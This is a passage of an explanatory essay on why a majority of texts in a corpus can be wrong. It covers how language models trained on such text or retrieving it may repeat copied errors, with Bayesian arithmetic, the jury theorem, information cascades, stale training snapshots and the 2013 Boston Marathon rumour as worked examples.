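# When the consensus of a text corpus diverges from the facts

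## What a text consensus is, and where models use it to judge claims

A text consensus is the answer that most texts in a collection, or corpus, give to a question. Each text counts equally, regardless of who wrote it or where the writer got the answer. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from one corpus and often search another before replying. People now ask these programs whether a claim is true, and companies use them to judge posts and disputes. The models' verdicts depend on what people have written, which can differ from what happened.

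In an invented example, a hundred web pages give 1931 as the year the footbridge opened in Dunmoor, a small town. They include travel guides, a local-history blog, an online encyclopedia and several lists of bridges. The only document with a different date is the scanned minutes of the town council, in which the clerk recorded the opening in June 1934. If somebody asks a chatbot when the bridge opened, which year should it give?

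That depends on how the pages came to agree. Suppose all hundred derive from a 1974 tourist brochure whose author misread a photo caption. Then 1934 is very probably right, and the hundred pages add almost no evidence to the brochure. Suppose instead that two newspapers sent reporters to an opening ceremony in 1931, that a mason carved that year into the parapet, and that the clerk's 1934 entry in the minutes recorded a reopening after repairs. Then 1931 is right. Because the count is a hundred to one in both cases, it can't be used to determine which year is correct.

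### Four things that are easy to confuse

People use "the consensus" to mean several things, which the Dunmoor case distinguishes. The simplest is the text consensus, the share of texts that give a certain answer. In this case, 100 of 101 texts give 1931, so the text consensus for that date is 99 per cent. Anyone who has the corpus can compute it. It can also change when the facts about the bridge don't. Ten more travel sites that give 1931 would raise it, and a search in another language may find a different majority.

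The independent reports behind the pages must be counted separately. A report is independent if its author gathered the information separately from other reporters. A copy takes its claim from an earlier text, whether word for word, edited or reworded. The origin is the observation, document or person at the start of a chain of copies. In the brochure history, 1931 and 1934 each have one origin, so the hundred-to-one majority becomes a tie. Only the quality of the two origins, a clerk writing at the time and a copywriter writing forty years later, can break it. Real cases are usually less clear-cut. A blogger who started from the brochure but also looked at an old map has added something, though less than a fresh report would, and how much less is a question for probability theory.

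Expert consensus is agreement among people who have examined the evidence. At Dunmoor, these might be an archivist, an engineer and a retired teacher who have all read the minutes. If none of them has put anything online, their agreement does not affect the share of texts that support a claim. Even a professor of engineering is not an expert in this sense if they merely repeat the date from the encyclopedia without examining the evidence.

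The last of these is the evidence itself, meaning anything that would probably look different if the bridge had opened in another year, such as the minutes, the contractor's invoices, a dated photograph, or the stone in the parapet. Experts can misread it, and it can mislead even a careful reader, since clerks make mistakes and masons carve dates in advance. Evidence is therefore still one step away from the fact, though no one can get closer once the witnesses are dead.

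An event leaves evidence, some people examine it, a few of them report what they found, and many others copy the reports. A count of texts comes at the end of this sequence, furthest from the event, and is by far the easiest thing to obtain. Getting back to the evidence is harder for a language model than for a historian, because a model that works from text cannot go and look at the parapet. It receives the minutes, invoices and brochure as text, just like the hundred pages, and has to work out from the texts alone which carry evidence and which repeat a claim.

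At least one developer asks its model to judge claims by evidence rather than by how often texts repeat them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, calls for Claude to base its level of confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is in tension with official scientific or government bodies, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. This standard is sensible but demanding, since a model that has mistaken a popular error for evidence would have what looks like good reason to overrule experts who are right.

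### How a language model reaches a verdict

A model can answer the Dunmoor question from what it learned in training, from documents that software fetches when the question arrives, or from both.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, clean them, filter out some harmful and duplicate material, and try to improve the balance of topics and sources. Pretraining follows and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pretraining, a language model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the piece that actually follows and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength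 of its internal connections, to make that piece more probable. This cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples.

Suppose that 101 passages in the corpus contain the words "The Dunmoor footbridge opened in", and that 100 of them continue with 1931. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give 1931 a probability of about 99 per cent. The procedure never compares the passages with the bridge. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) states that "models compress text, not reality". But the paper starts from the observation that models tend to prefer the correct answer to a question even though their training corpora contain contradictory ones. Frequency matching is therefore a useful baseline, and real models can depart from it in either direction.

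Two features of pretraining make the Dunmoor error hard for the model to spot. The finished weights contain no list of the training pages, so the model cannot look up which pages gave 1931 or check whether they share an origin. Duplicate filtering removes many word-for-word copies, but a travel guide that rewords the brochure can pass as a new text.

A model's pretraining data also has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which it contains little or nothing. People keep writing about events for years, so the data contains less about the last months before the cutoff than will eventually be written. If a historian publishes the council minutes after the cutoff, a model that relies on pretraining alone will keep answering 1931, and its tone may not show that the answer is out of date.

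Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training. They show it selected examples of good answers and reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, as code and arithmetic can. This can add specialist knowledge, but when the model judges claims, post-training probably has more effect on its behavior: whether it follows the question, how much doubt it expresses, and when it abstains (declines to give a verdict because the evidence does not settle the matter). Anthropic wants Claude to admit uncertainty, but also considers it dishonest to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy. To meet both standards, a model has to distinguish cases where the evidence about the bridge is divided from cases where only the pages disagree.

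A model can also judge a claim using retrieval. Software around the model sends a query to a search engine or database, then gives the model the text of some of the results along with the user's question. The model uses that text when it writes its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models from systems for this reason. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access and other components. Retrieval also keeps a model current without repeating pretraining. This can be seen publicly on the social network X, where users can bring Grok, a chatbot from xAI, into a conversation. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, describes users who argued with Grok over errors that often came from gaps in its knowledge of current events, after which the model might retrieve newer material.

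A model that uses retrieval can still depend on the text consensus. A search for the age of the Dunmoor footbridge may well return ten of the hundred pages, all in agreement, and miss the scanned minutes, which have faded type and no links pointing to them. The model was also trained on those hundred pages, so the search results can look like confirmation of what it had already learned. A search for the council's 1934 minutes would have revealed the conflict.

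The choice of query and collection therefore matters a lot. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested language models on more than 6,000 political claims. In one condition the models had only their built-in knowledge, in another some of them could search the web, and in a third they received summaries from a curated database of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet. A curated collection shortens the chain of copies because somebody has already examined the claims, but its users then have to trust whoever chose its contents.

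### Checking facts, moderating content and settling disputes

Fact-checking is the most visible of the three uses. For example, someone who sees a post on X repeating a rumour that Donald Trump has died in office can tag Grok in a reply and ask whether it is true, and Grok answers publicly in the thread. The dataset behind *@Grok Is This True?* holds 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind, made to Grok and its competitor Perplexity between February and September 2025. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that by March 2026, tens of thousands of users a day were asking Grok to check something they had seen on X.

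Estimates of how much of the traffic is fact-checking vary with the method. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a share of 7.6 per cent of interactions with the two bots. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) assigned a single purpose to each prompt in 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and classed 17.8 per cent as verification. Mei and colleagues allowed each exchange to have several labels and found 21.7 per cent in a sample from that autumn. The three studies also covered different periods and languages, so their figures do not show a trend. By any of these estimates, checking claims is a routine use of the chatbot. The replies also add new text to X, whose data xAI has supplied to Grok both for training and for use when it answers, so a verdict can in principle become part of the material for later ones.

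In content moderation, the model's judgement decides what happens to a post. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had begun testing tools built on large language models to sift posts and enforce its rules. Much moderation, such as removing spam, doesn't require a judgement about the facts. The text consensus matters when a rule bans false claims. Suppose a platform bans false information about voting, and a post announces that a polling station has moved. If the council changed the venue yesterday, nearly every web page that lists the polling station will still have the old address, and a model that goes by the majority will remove a correct and useful post.

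People also use models to judge disputes between two parties. Users on X tag Grok and ask "Who is right?", a prompt that Bobek and colleagues give as an example of debate. More formally, the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to the courts, announced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction cases argued on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The parties check the system's understanding of their submissions, and a human arbitrator revises the outcome if necessary and confirms it before issuing an award. The outcome in such a case depends mostly on the texts in the case file and little on web pages.

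The open web matters much more on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and sometimes disagree afterwards about what happened. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) had models with web search rule on 259 contested outcomes in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* They trace such disputes to ambiguous wording, inconsistent reporting and events that are still developing. When reports conflict, a model that searches the web has to decide whether the account that appears in more articles is also the better-informed one.

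### When the majority of texts is wrong

The text consensus is right on most questions. Thousands of pages agree on the capital of Portugal or the boiling point of water because many people have checked these easily verified facts, and copying a true claim does no harm. A lone document that contradicts a hundred pages is more often a typing error, a joke or a crank's theory than a reliable record such as council minutes. A model that habitually sided with the lone document would be wrong far more often than one that followed the majority.

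A narrower and more useful question is under which identifiable conditions the text consensus goes wrong, and whether a model can detect them when it answers. Research may reveal a condition that a model can't detect in the time it has. An archivist with a week could establish that the Dunmoor pages all descend from the brochure. A model has seconds and must rely on traces in the texts, such as a shared turn of phrase, an odd detail that recurs in every page, or the absence of any page older than 1974. If it finds these traces, it should give 1934 as the likelier date and mention that most web pages give 1931 and where they seem to have got it. If it finds the two dates but can't discover where either came from, it should report both and leave the question open.

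Some disagreements lie outside this question because no fact decides them. "Who's the best football player, Messi or Ronaldo?" is another of the debate prompts that Bobek and colleagues list. Mei and colleagues found that users also ask Grok whether it is just to give Ukraine military support if more people will die as a result. A corpus may well contain a majority opinion on either point, and a model may repeat it, but no record could show the majority to be mistaken. Anthropic asks Claude to try to represent several perspectives on political and social topics that lack empirical or moral consensus. Many real disputes involve both kinds of question. For example, how many people a war has killed is a question of fact, even when it comes up in an argument about whether to fight.

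A dispute can also be about what a word means. Wen and colleagues describe a Polymarket case in which traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in public in a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called that a suit, and others objected that it lacked a tie or wasn't a matching set. They disagreed about the word, so better evidence about the clothes would not have helped. How most people use the word "suit" is partly a fact about texts, so counting its uses is relevant here in a way that counting claims about the date of a bridge is not.

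Language models sometimes fabricate false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, and these need not come from any source. If a model gives 1937 for the Dunmoor footbridge and no page has that date, the model has not been misled by its corpus, as it would be if it repeated the brochure's date. The two errors can look identical to the person who asked. Searching for the claim helps to distinguish them, because a popular error appears on existing pages, while an invented one usually appears on none until somebody publishes the model's answer.

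## When agreement among reports is evidence, and how copying weakens it

Agreement between two reports supports a claim to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. This support can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief. The calculation starts with the odds on the claim before any report arrives and multiplies them by each report's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that report if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

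Suppose the Dunmoor footbridge opened in either 1931 or 1934, and both years are equally likely at the outset, so the odds are 1 to 1. A report from someone who gets such questions right 65 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. If that person reports 1931, the odds on 1931 become 1.86 to 1, a probability of 0.65. A second report of 1931, from someone equally reliable who investigated separately, multiplies the odds by 1.86 again and raises the probability to 0.775. Three independent reports give odds of 6.4 to 1, or about 0.865, and ten give 488 to 1, or 0.998.

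Now suppose nine of the ten reports are copies of the remaining one. The copies would have matched it whichever year was right, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 0.65. A reader who treats all ten as independent still arrives at 0.998, and so expects to be wrong in about 1 of every 490 such cases, but is wrong in 35 of every 100.

The same arithmetic applies to the hundred web pages and the council minutes. If the copywriter behind the pages is right 65 per cent of the time and the clerk 95 per cent, the clerk's entry has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of 1934, while the brochure and all the pages copied from it together have a ratio of 1.86 in favour of their date. With even starting odds, the probability of 1934 is then about 0.91. Starting odds also matter. A claim with starting odds of 1 to 100, such as a report that the bridge was once in another town,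 reaches a probability of only about 6 per cent after three independent reports from people who are right 65 per cent of the time.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a result about majorities, now called the jury theorem. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and votes for the answer they believe. The voters are also independent given the truth, meaning that whichever answer is right, one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority in a group of three or more is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its reliability rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 65 per cent of the time, the majority is right 72 per cent of the time in a group of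 three, 85 per cent in a group of eleven and about 99.9 per cent in a group of 101.

If independent voters each do slightly worse than chance, the majority of a larger group is less likely to be right. Among 101 such voters who are each right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time. This can happen without any copying when a question has a tempting wrong answer. Copying causes a different problem because it breaks the independence condition. If 101 pages all follow one brochure, their majority is right exactly as often as the brochure.

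Before the votes are counted, the theorem gives the chance that the majority will be right. After the count, if the voters are equally reliable and independent, that chance depends on the margin. Votes of 52 to 49 and 3 to 0 both have a margin of three, so in each case the probability that the majority is right is 0.865, although the winning shares are 51 and 100 per cent. A text consensus measures the share of texts that give an answer, so it is a poor measure of evidence even when nobody has copied anything.

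Independent agreement can also be stronger evidence when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose there are eleven possible years for the opening, and a reporter who errs is equally likely to pick any of the ten wrong ones. If two independent reporters who are each right 65 per cent of the time agree on a year, they are right about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent when there are only two possible years. Some algorithms for detecting copies look for shared errors because independent reporters would rarely make the same mistake.

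### Reports that are partly dependent

For numerical estimates, a simple formula gives the worth of partly dependent reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit it to the decision theorists Clemen and Winkler. If the errors of k sources follow a normal distribution, all have the same variance, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, then the effective number of sources is

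k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

If ten newspapers each estimate the size of a march with a standard error of 1,000 people, and their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of about 316. But suppose several papers worked from the same aerial photograph, and the correlation between any two errors is 0.3. The ten estimates are then equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7, independent ones, and the standard error of the average is about 608, nearly twice what a reader who assumed independence would calculate. More newspapers would barely help, because averaging does not remove an error they all share. At the same correlation, a hundred newspapers are equivalent to 3.26 independent estimates, and no number of them can exceed the equivalent of 1/0.3, or 3.33.

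The formula does not apply exactly to yes-or-no claims, whose errors cannot be normally distributed. To test how language models combine reports, Shao and colleagues worked out the exact values for a small case. Two sources each have an impression of a hidden fact, which is either true or false, and each source produces three reports, which may distort that impression. Every report is right 65 per cent of the time, but the correlation between reports from the same source varies. The researchers compared the exact probability with the results of two rules, one that counts all six reports as independent and one that counts only the earliest report from each source. The errors below are average squared differences from the exact probability.

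| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports from one source, in independent reports | Error from counting every report | Error from counting one report per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.0447 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0296 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source raise the probability of an even-odds claim to about 0.74. Counting them as one report gives 0.65, which is too low, and counting all three in full gives 0.865, which is too high. Full counting does less damage at this correlation, while counting once does less at 0.6. The popular advice to count each source once is exactly right only for pure copies. A shared label is a poor guide to the correlation, since three reporters from one newspaper may each have interviewed different witnesses. Taking the majority answer among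 a source's three reports and counting it as one report gives an error of 0.0052 at a correlation of 0.3, well below the error of either rule in the table.

A copy can be stronger evidence than an independent report if the copier checks it. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, imagines a student who copies a classmate's answers but has a 50 per cent chance of spotting and correcting each mistake. If the classmate is right 65 per cent of the time and the copier never spoils a right answer, their agreement is twice as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong. Agreement therefore raises the probability that the answer is right from 0.65 to about 0.79, slightly more than the 0.775 that would result from the agreement of an independent reporter who is also right 65 per cent of the time. An encyclopedia editor who takes the date of a bridge from a brochure may add similar support,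 but only by looking for contrary records rather than just rewording the brochure.

### Whether followers add weight

In philosophy the best-known argument that copied agreement adds nothing comes from Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*. A novice has two experts who disagree and wonders whether to trust the one with more colleagues on their side. The argument begins from the premise that the novice should revise their belief by likelihood ratios. If expert X believes a claim and expert Y then agrees, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by

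If X already believes a claim, Y's agreement is further evidence for it only when Y is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. The strength of that evidence is the ratio P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is false). If Y copies X whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence to X's.

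Beyond probability theory, the argument assumes that some people would follow X just as readily if X were wrong. A guru's slavish disciples always agree with him, so the probability that they agree is 1 whether he is right or wrong, and the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 80 or 40 per cent of the time, as long as Y does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector and concludes that the novice gains nothing from their agreement. Y's agreement counts as further evidence only if the novice has reason to think that Y might have caught X's mistake, either by investigating separately or by examining X's reasons critically.

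The philosopher John Pollock objected that, without evidence to the contrary, people may assume that one expert's opinion has no bearing on another's. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share teachers and influences. This seems right for experts and even more so for web pages, where copying takes almost no effort.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, disputes the claim that non-independent agreement never adds weight. He argues that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, reconstruct this as the assumption that a novice's probabilities for an expert X stay fixed when a follower, Y, agrees with X. But the novice may not know how good X is. Someone who follows a weather forecaster may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, in which case their deference is evidence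 about the forecaster.

An invented example makes the dispute more precise. Suppose a novice hears a forecaster predict frost. The forecaster is equally likely to be skilled or a guesser. Skilled forecasters are right 90 per cent of the time, and guessers half the time. If the probability of frost was 0.50 beforehand, the forecast raises it to 0.70. The novice's neighbour cannot forecast but has followed forecasters for years, and relies on 80 per cent of the skilled ones and 20 per cent of the guessers. If this neighbour repeats the forecast, the novice should raise the probability to 0.82, even though the neighbour adds no observation of the weather.

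Coady's objection does not refute the calculation in *Experts*, because the neighbour is not a non-discriminating reflector. From the novice's point of view, the neighbour repeats the forecast about 59 per cent of the time when it is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong, since right forecasts come more often from skilled forecasters. The objection does show that fewer followers are worthless as evidence than the guru story suggests. How much this strengthens the evidence from a majority depends on whether its members judged the leader separately. If a hundred neighbours all read the same review of the forecaster, their agreement counts as roughly one judgement.

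Jennifer Lackey's *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) argues that even an opinion wholly dependent on someone else's can add support. Lackey distinguishes parroting from autonomous dependence, in which a person assesses the source, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what they already know. These checks could have led the person to reject the claim, so their agreement adds support. Parroting adds none, but someone who believes blindly is not rational enough to count as the equal of the expert they parrot. Lackey concludes that we don't need a principle that discounts dependent opinions among equals.

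Barnett answers with a case in which Dawn judges a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people judge it from its strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn says the chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. Everyone has been equally rational, and the millions may have learned their method without copying anyone. An onlooker should still give the two answers equal odds, because the millions all applied the same method correctly and so were bound to agree. Similarly, two language models trained on much the same text could make the same mistake without either having seen the other's answer.

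Barnett therefore defines dependence by what an observer could have predicted. One opinion depends completely on another if an observer who knew the second could have been certain of the first in advance. An opinion that depends completely on others adds no evidence to them. This definition accommodates Lackey's best cases, because an observer who doesn't know whether the follower will approve of the source learns something when the follower does. Barnett adds that the unpredictable part of an opinion must bear on the question. In his example, a student rolls a die, writes down the opposite of a classmate's answer on a six, and copies the answer otherwise. Nobody can predict the student's answer with certainty, but only because of the die, so it adds no evidence about the question. Random transcription errors likewise make copied web pages differ from one another without adding evidence.

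### Information cascades

A majority can be worthless as evidence even when everyone in it thinks carefully. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, 1992) studies people who face the same choice one after another. Each has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not their evidence.

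Suppose bloggers try to date the Dunmoor bridge from separate, blurry photographs, each of which points to the right year 65 per cent of the time. The true year is 1934. Ana's photograph seems to point to 1931, so Ana posts 1931. Ben's photograph does too, and Ben posts the same year. Carla's photograph points to 1934, but Carla can infer that Ana and Ben each had evidence for 1931. Two pieces of evidence against one of equal strength leave a probability of 0.65 for 1931, so Carla also posts 1931. Dev knows that Carla would have posted 1931 whatever the photograph showed, and so learns nothing from Carla's post. Dev is therefore in the same position as Carla and posts 1931 too, as does every later blogger.

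If bloggers trust their own photograph whenever the evidence is tied, a cascade starts as soon as one year leads by two posts. The cascade settles on the right year 77.5 per cent of the time. Even if a thousand people join it, their agreement is no stronger evidence than two independent reports that agree. If the first 101 bloggers had published their photographs, readers could have combined them and identified the right year about 99.9 per cent of the time.

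Carla is a hard case for Lackey's distinction. She assessed the others' reliability and weighed their conclusion against separate evidence, which is autonomous dependence by any ordinary standard. But her post is worthless as evidence to a reader who understands the sequence, as Barnett's definition implies. Coady uses the economics literature on cascades to show what is true in Goldman's principle, but still gives a qualified defence of relying on the number of people who agree.

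Cascades are also fragile. If Carla had posted 1931 but added that the photograph looked more like 1934, readers would know of two observations for 1931 and one for 1934. Dev, whose photograph also points to 1934, would then face a tie and could post 1934. A short post that describes what its author saw can be more useful to a reader than many pages that give only a conclusion.

### When deference is reasonable

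It is still unwise to reject a consensus whenever its members may have influenced one another. A person who always sided against the majority of eleven independent reporters, each right 65 per cent of the time, would be wrong 85 per cent of the time. If all eleven had copied one report, that person would still be wrong 65 per cent of the time. Learning that pages are copies should lower a reader's confidence in their claim from 0.998 to 0.65. To lower it below one half, the reader needs contrary evidence, such as the clerk's minutes, or a reason to think the original source is usually wrong.

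People who reject an expert consensus tend to know less about the subject. *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) compared what people knew about several scientific issues with what they thought they knew. The strongest opponents of the consensus scored lowest on factual questions and rated their own understanding highest. These results suggest that confidence is a bad reason to trust a lay dissenter. They do not give an error rate for dissenting scientists, who may have examined the evidence closely.

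Climate science is the standard test case for Goldman's argument, which might seem to favour a few sceptics who examined the data themselves over a large majority who rely on colleagues. Coady answers that climate scientists are good judges of which colleagues to trust, so their agreement counts as evidence even where they did not do the work themselves. Alexandra (2014) finds this answer persuasive in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*. Goldman also allows that a novice might be justified in siding with the majority when almost all other experts agree and the novice has reason to think them somewhat reliable and somewhat independent. Goldman and Coady therefore disagree more about evenly divided experts than about a near-unanimous field.

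Coady extends this defence to rumours, arguing that people tend not to pass on what they find implausible, so each retelling filters out some falsehoods. Alexandra objects that a group with shared false beliefs will find false rumours plausible, as medieval antisemites did with stories of ritual murder. But workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more accurate as they circulate, because colleagues care whether a rumour about their jobs is true, some of them can check it, and an unreliable teller loses credibility. A travel site that gives the wrong year for a footbridge faces little of this pressure.

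Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) gives a broader account of when to defer to a consensus. Scientists might agree because they know something, but also through luck, a shared bias or a political decision to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid serious disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. When knowledge explains the agreement better than these alternatives do, outsiders may infer that the claim is true.

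Miller gives three conditions for treating agreement among experts as evidence. The experts must share standards of evidence and basic terms, so that they are agreeing on the same thing. Several different lines of evidence must appear to support the claim. And the experts must be socially diverse, which makes it less likely that a common interest or prejudice explains their agreement. Each condition is a matter of degree. A consensus can also have a few dissenters, and Miller counts the agreement that HIV causes AIDS as a consensus even though a handful of scientists deny it.

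Miller criticises Goldman for seeming to prize isolated experts, when groups that deliberate and divide up the work often do better. This is only partly fair, since Goldman gives weight to people who examine another expert's reasons. But calculating a likelihood ratio for one follower at a time can miss what a group achieves by arguing. The arithmetic of the copier who catches half of all mistakes supports the same point. *Value of independence between experts* adds that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints should accept fewer false hypotheses, which is a related reason to want diverse experts.

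### How people judge copied reports

Ordinary readers often fail to make these distinctions, even when they have the information they need. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) ran four experiments in which people read several texts that mostly agreed. The agreeing texts drew on different primary sources in the true-consensus condition and on the same one in the false-consensus condition. Participants were about equally confident in the conclusion in both conditions, even when they had just said that a consensus from several sources was more believable than one from a single source.

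The result may partly reflect a reasonable doubt that different sources are independent, since two articles that cite different economists may still rely on the same government statistics. *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes, 2022) tested this explanation in four further experiments. The illusion appeared when it was unclear whether the primary sources were independent. When the researchers made the sources' independence clear, participants were more confident in the true consensus than in the false one. People can therefore use information about sources, but they seem to need it stated explicitly.

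Economists call the failure to discount dependent reports correlation neglect. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann measured it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated a hidden number and earned more for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced a separate noisy estimate of the number. One group received all four estimates. The other received A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, each giving the average of A's estimate and one of the others. Participants knew how the reports were calculated, so they could recover the other three estimates with simple arithmetic.

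Suppose A's estimate is 1,000 and the other three are each 200, so the average is 400. The second group sees 1,000 and three messages of 600, and these four numbers average 700. Someone who takes that average gives A's estimate a weight of five eighths instead of one quarter. Many participants made roughly this mistake, so their beliefs swung too far, though some people corrected almost fully for the overlap and others hardly at all.

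Most participants could do the arithmetic but had trouble noticing the overlap and working out what to do about it. Their answers improved a great deal when the task was simpler or when prompts drew attention to the original estimates.

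## First reports, late corrections and errors that spread by citation

Suppose a storm brings down the Dunmoor footbridge at six in the evening. A local reporter with a seven o'clock deadline hears a paramedic say "four gone" and reports that four people have died. The paramedic meant that four people had gone to hospital. A news agency picks up the story, and by midnight forty other sites have published it, each with small changes. Over the next week fifteen columnists mention the four deaths in columns about neglected bridges. None of them checks the number, because they are writing about maintenance.

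The reporter's newspaper corrects its page the next morning. Six of the forty sites do the same, and ten other outlets publish new stories that report no deaths. A web crawler, a program that downloads pages in bulk, then stores 49 pages that report the four deaths (34 uncorrected reprints and 15 columns) and 17 that don't. The text consensus is therefore 74 per cent in favour of an error that the newspaper has already corrected.

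If the crawler also visited on the first night, it has an earlier snapshot of 41 pages, all wrong. Pooling the two snapshots gives 90 wrong pages and 17 right ones. A filter that removes exact duplicates reduces the wrong pages to 56, because each of the 34 unchanged reprints now counts only once. But the filter keeps both the wrong and the corrected versions of the other seven pages, because their text differs.

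### Why old versions outnumber new ones

Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated web snapshots. *RedPajama* (2024) describes a dataset built from these snapshots. Its builders removed duplicates by working backwards from the newest snapshot, so only the latest copy of an unchanged page remains. This order is sensible, but it doesn't remove old versions of a page that differ from the new one.

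In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how out of date this makes a model. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then computed a model's perplexity on each month's versions, which is low when the model predicts the text well. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, as opposed to the cutoff its developer reports.

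The training data for one model, also called RedPajama, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best fitted Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from before 2023. Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New web snapshots contain a lot of old text, so a 2023 snapshot can hold Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2016. Filters also miss near-copies. One dataset kept two documents that differed only in spacing. The developers of another dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site but still collected its articles from other sites that had copied them.

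Removing duplicates can even make a model's knowledge older. The developers of a training collection called the Pile deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it matched that month closely. Removing the extra copies moved the effective cutoff earlier, because the chosen version no longer outweighed the old ones from the crawl. For New York Times articles, which aren't continually revised like Wikipedia pages, the models' effective cutoffs agreed with the reported ones.

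These models are several years old, and low perplexity shows only that a page's wording is predictable to a model, not what the model will answer. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) extended the perplexity measurements to five more models. It also tested small models from the open OLMo 2 family on 18 recurring facts, with three wordings of each question. The recency of the answers did not clearly indicate a single year.

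Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They compiled 8,746 changes of office, such as a new head of government or chief executive, and asked four small open models who held each post. In 53 to 54 per cent of cases, the model gave the former holder a higher probability than the successor. Sometimes the model had never learned the newer name. In other cases it had learned both names but favoured the old one. These conflicts made up between 4 and 10 per cent of the cases in which a model could produce the newer name. Adding a phrase such as "As of 2024" to the question brought out the successor in 61 to 81 per cent of the conflicts. The researchers suspect that the models favour older names because those names appeared more often in the training data, but they tested this only indirectly.

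### A wrongly named suspect

On 15 April 2013 two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon. Three days later the FBI published photographs of two suspects and asked the public to help identify them. Some Twitter and Reddit users thought one of them looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student who had been missing for a month. Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, traced the rumour through a collection of about 10.6 million tweets. The timeline below combines their counts with details from *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2015).

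| Time (Boston) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April, 5:10 pm | The FBI publishes the photographs |
| 7:39 pm | A former classmate tweets that Tripathi resembles one of the suspects |
| 8 pm to 2 am | One to three tweets a minute link Tripathi to the bombing, most of them speculative |
| 19 April, 2:43 am | A tweet states that Boston police have identified Tripathi as a suspect |
| 2:50 am | A second tweet attributes this to the police scanner |
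| 2:40 to 3 am | False tweets rise from 40 to 4,690 per ten minutes |
| 3 to 4 am | Tripathi's sister misses 58 phone calls |
| About 6:40 am | The FBI and news outlets name the real suspects, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev |
| 23 April | Searchers find the body of Tripathi, who died weeks before the bombing |

(Starbird and colleagues print "pm" for the two tweets at 2:43 and 2:50, but their own counts place them in the night.)

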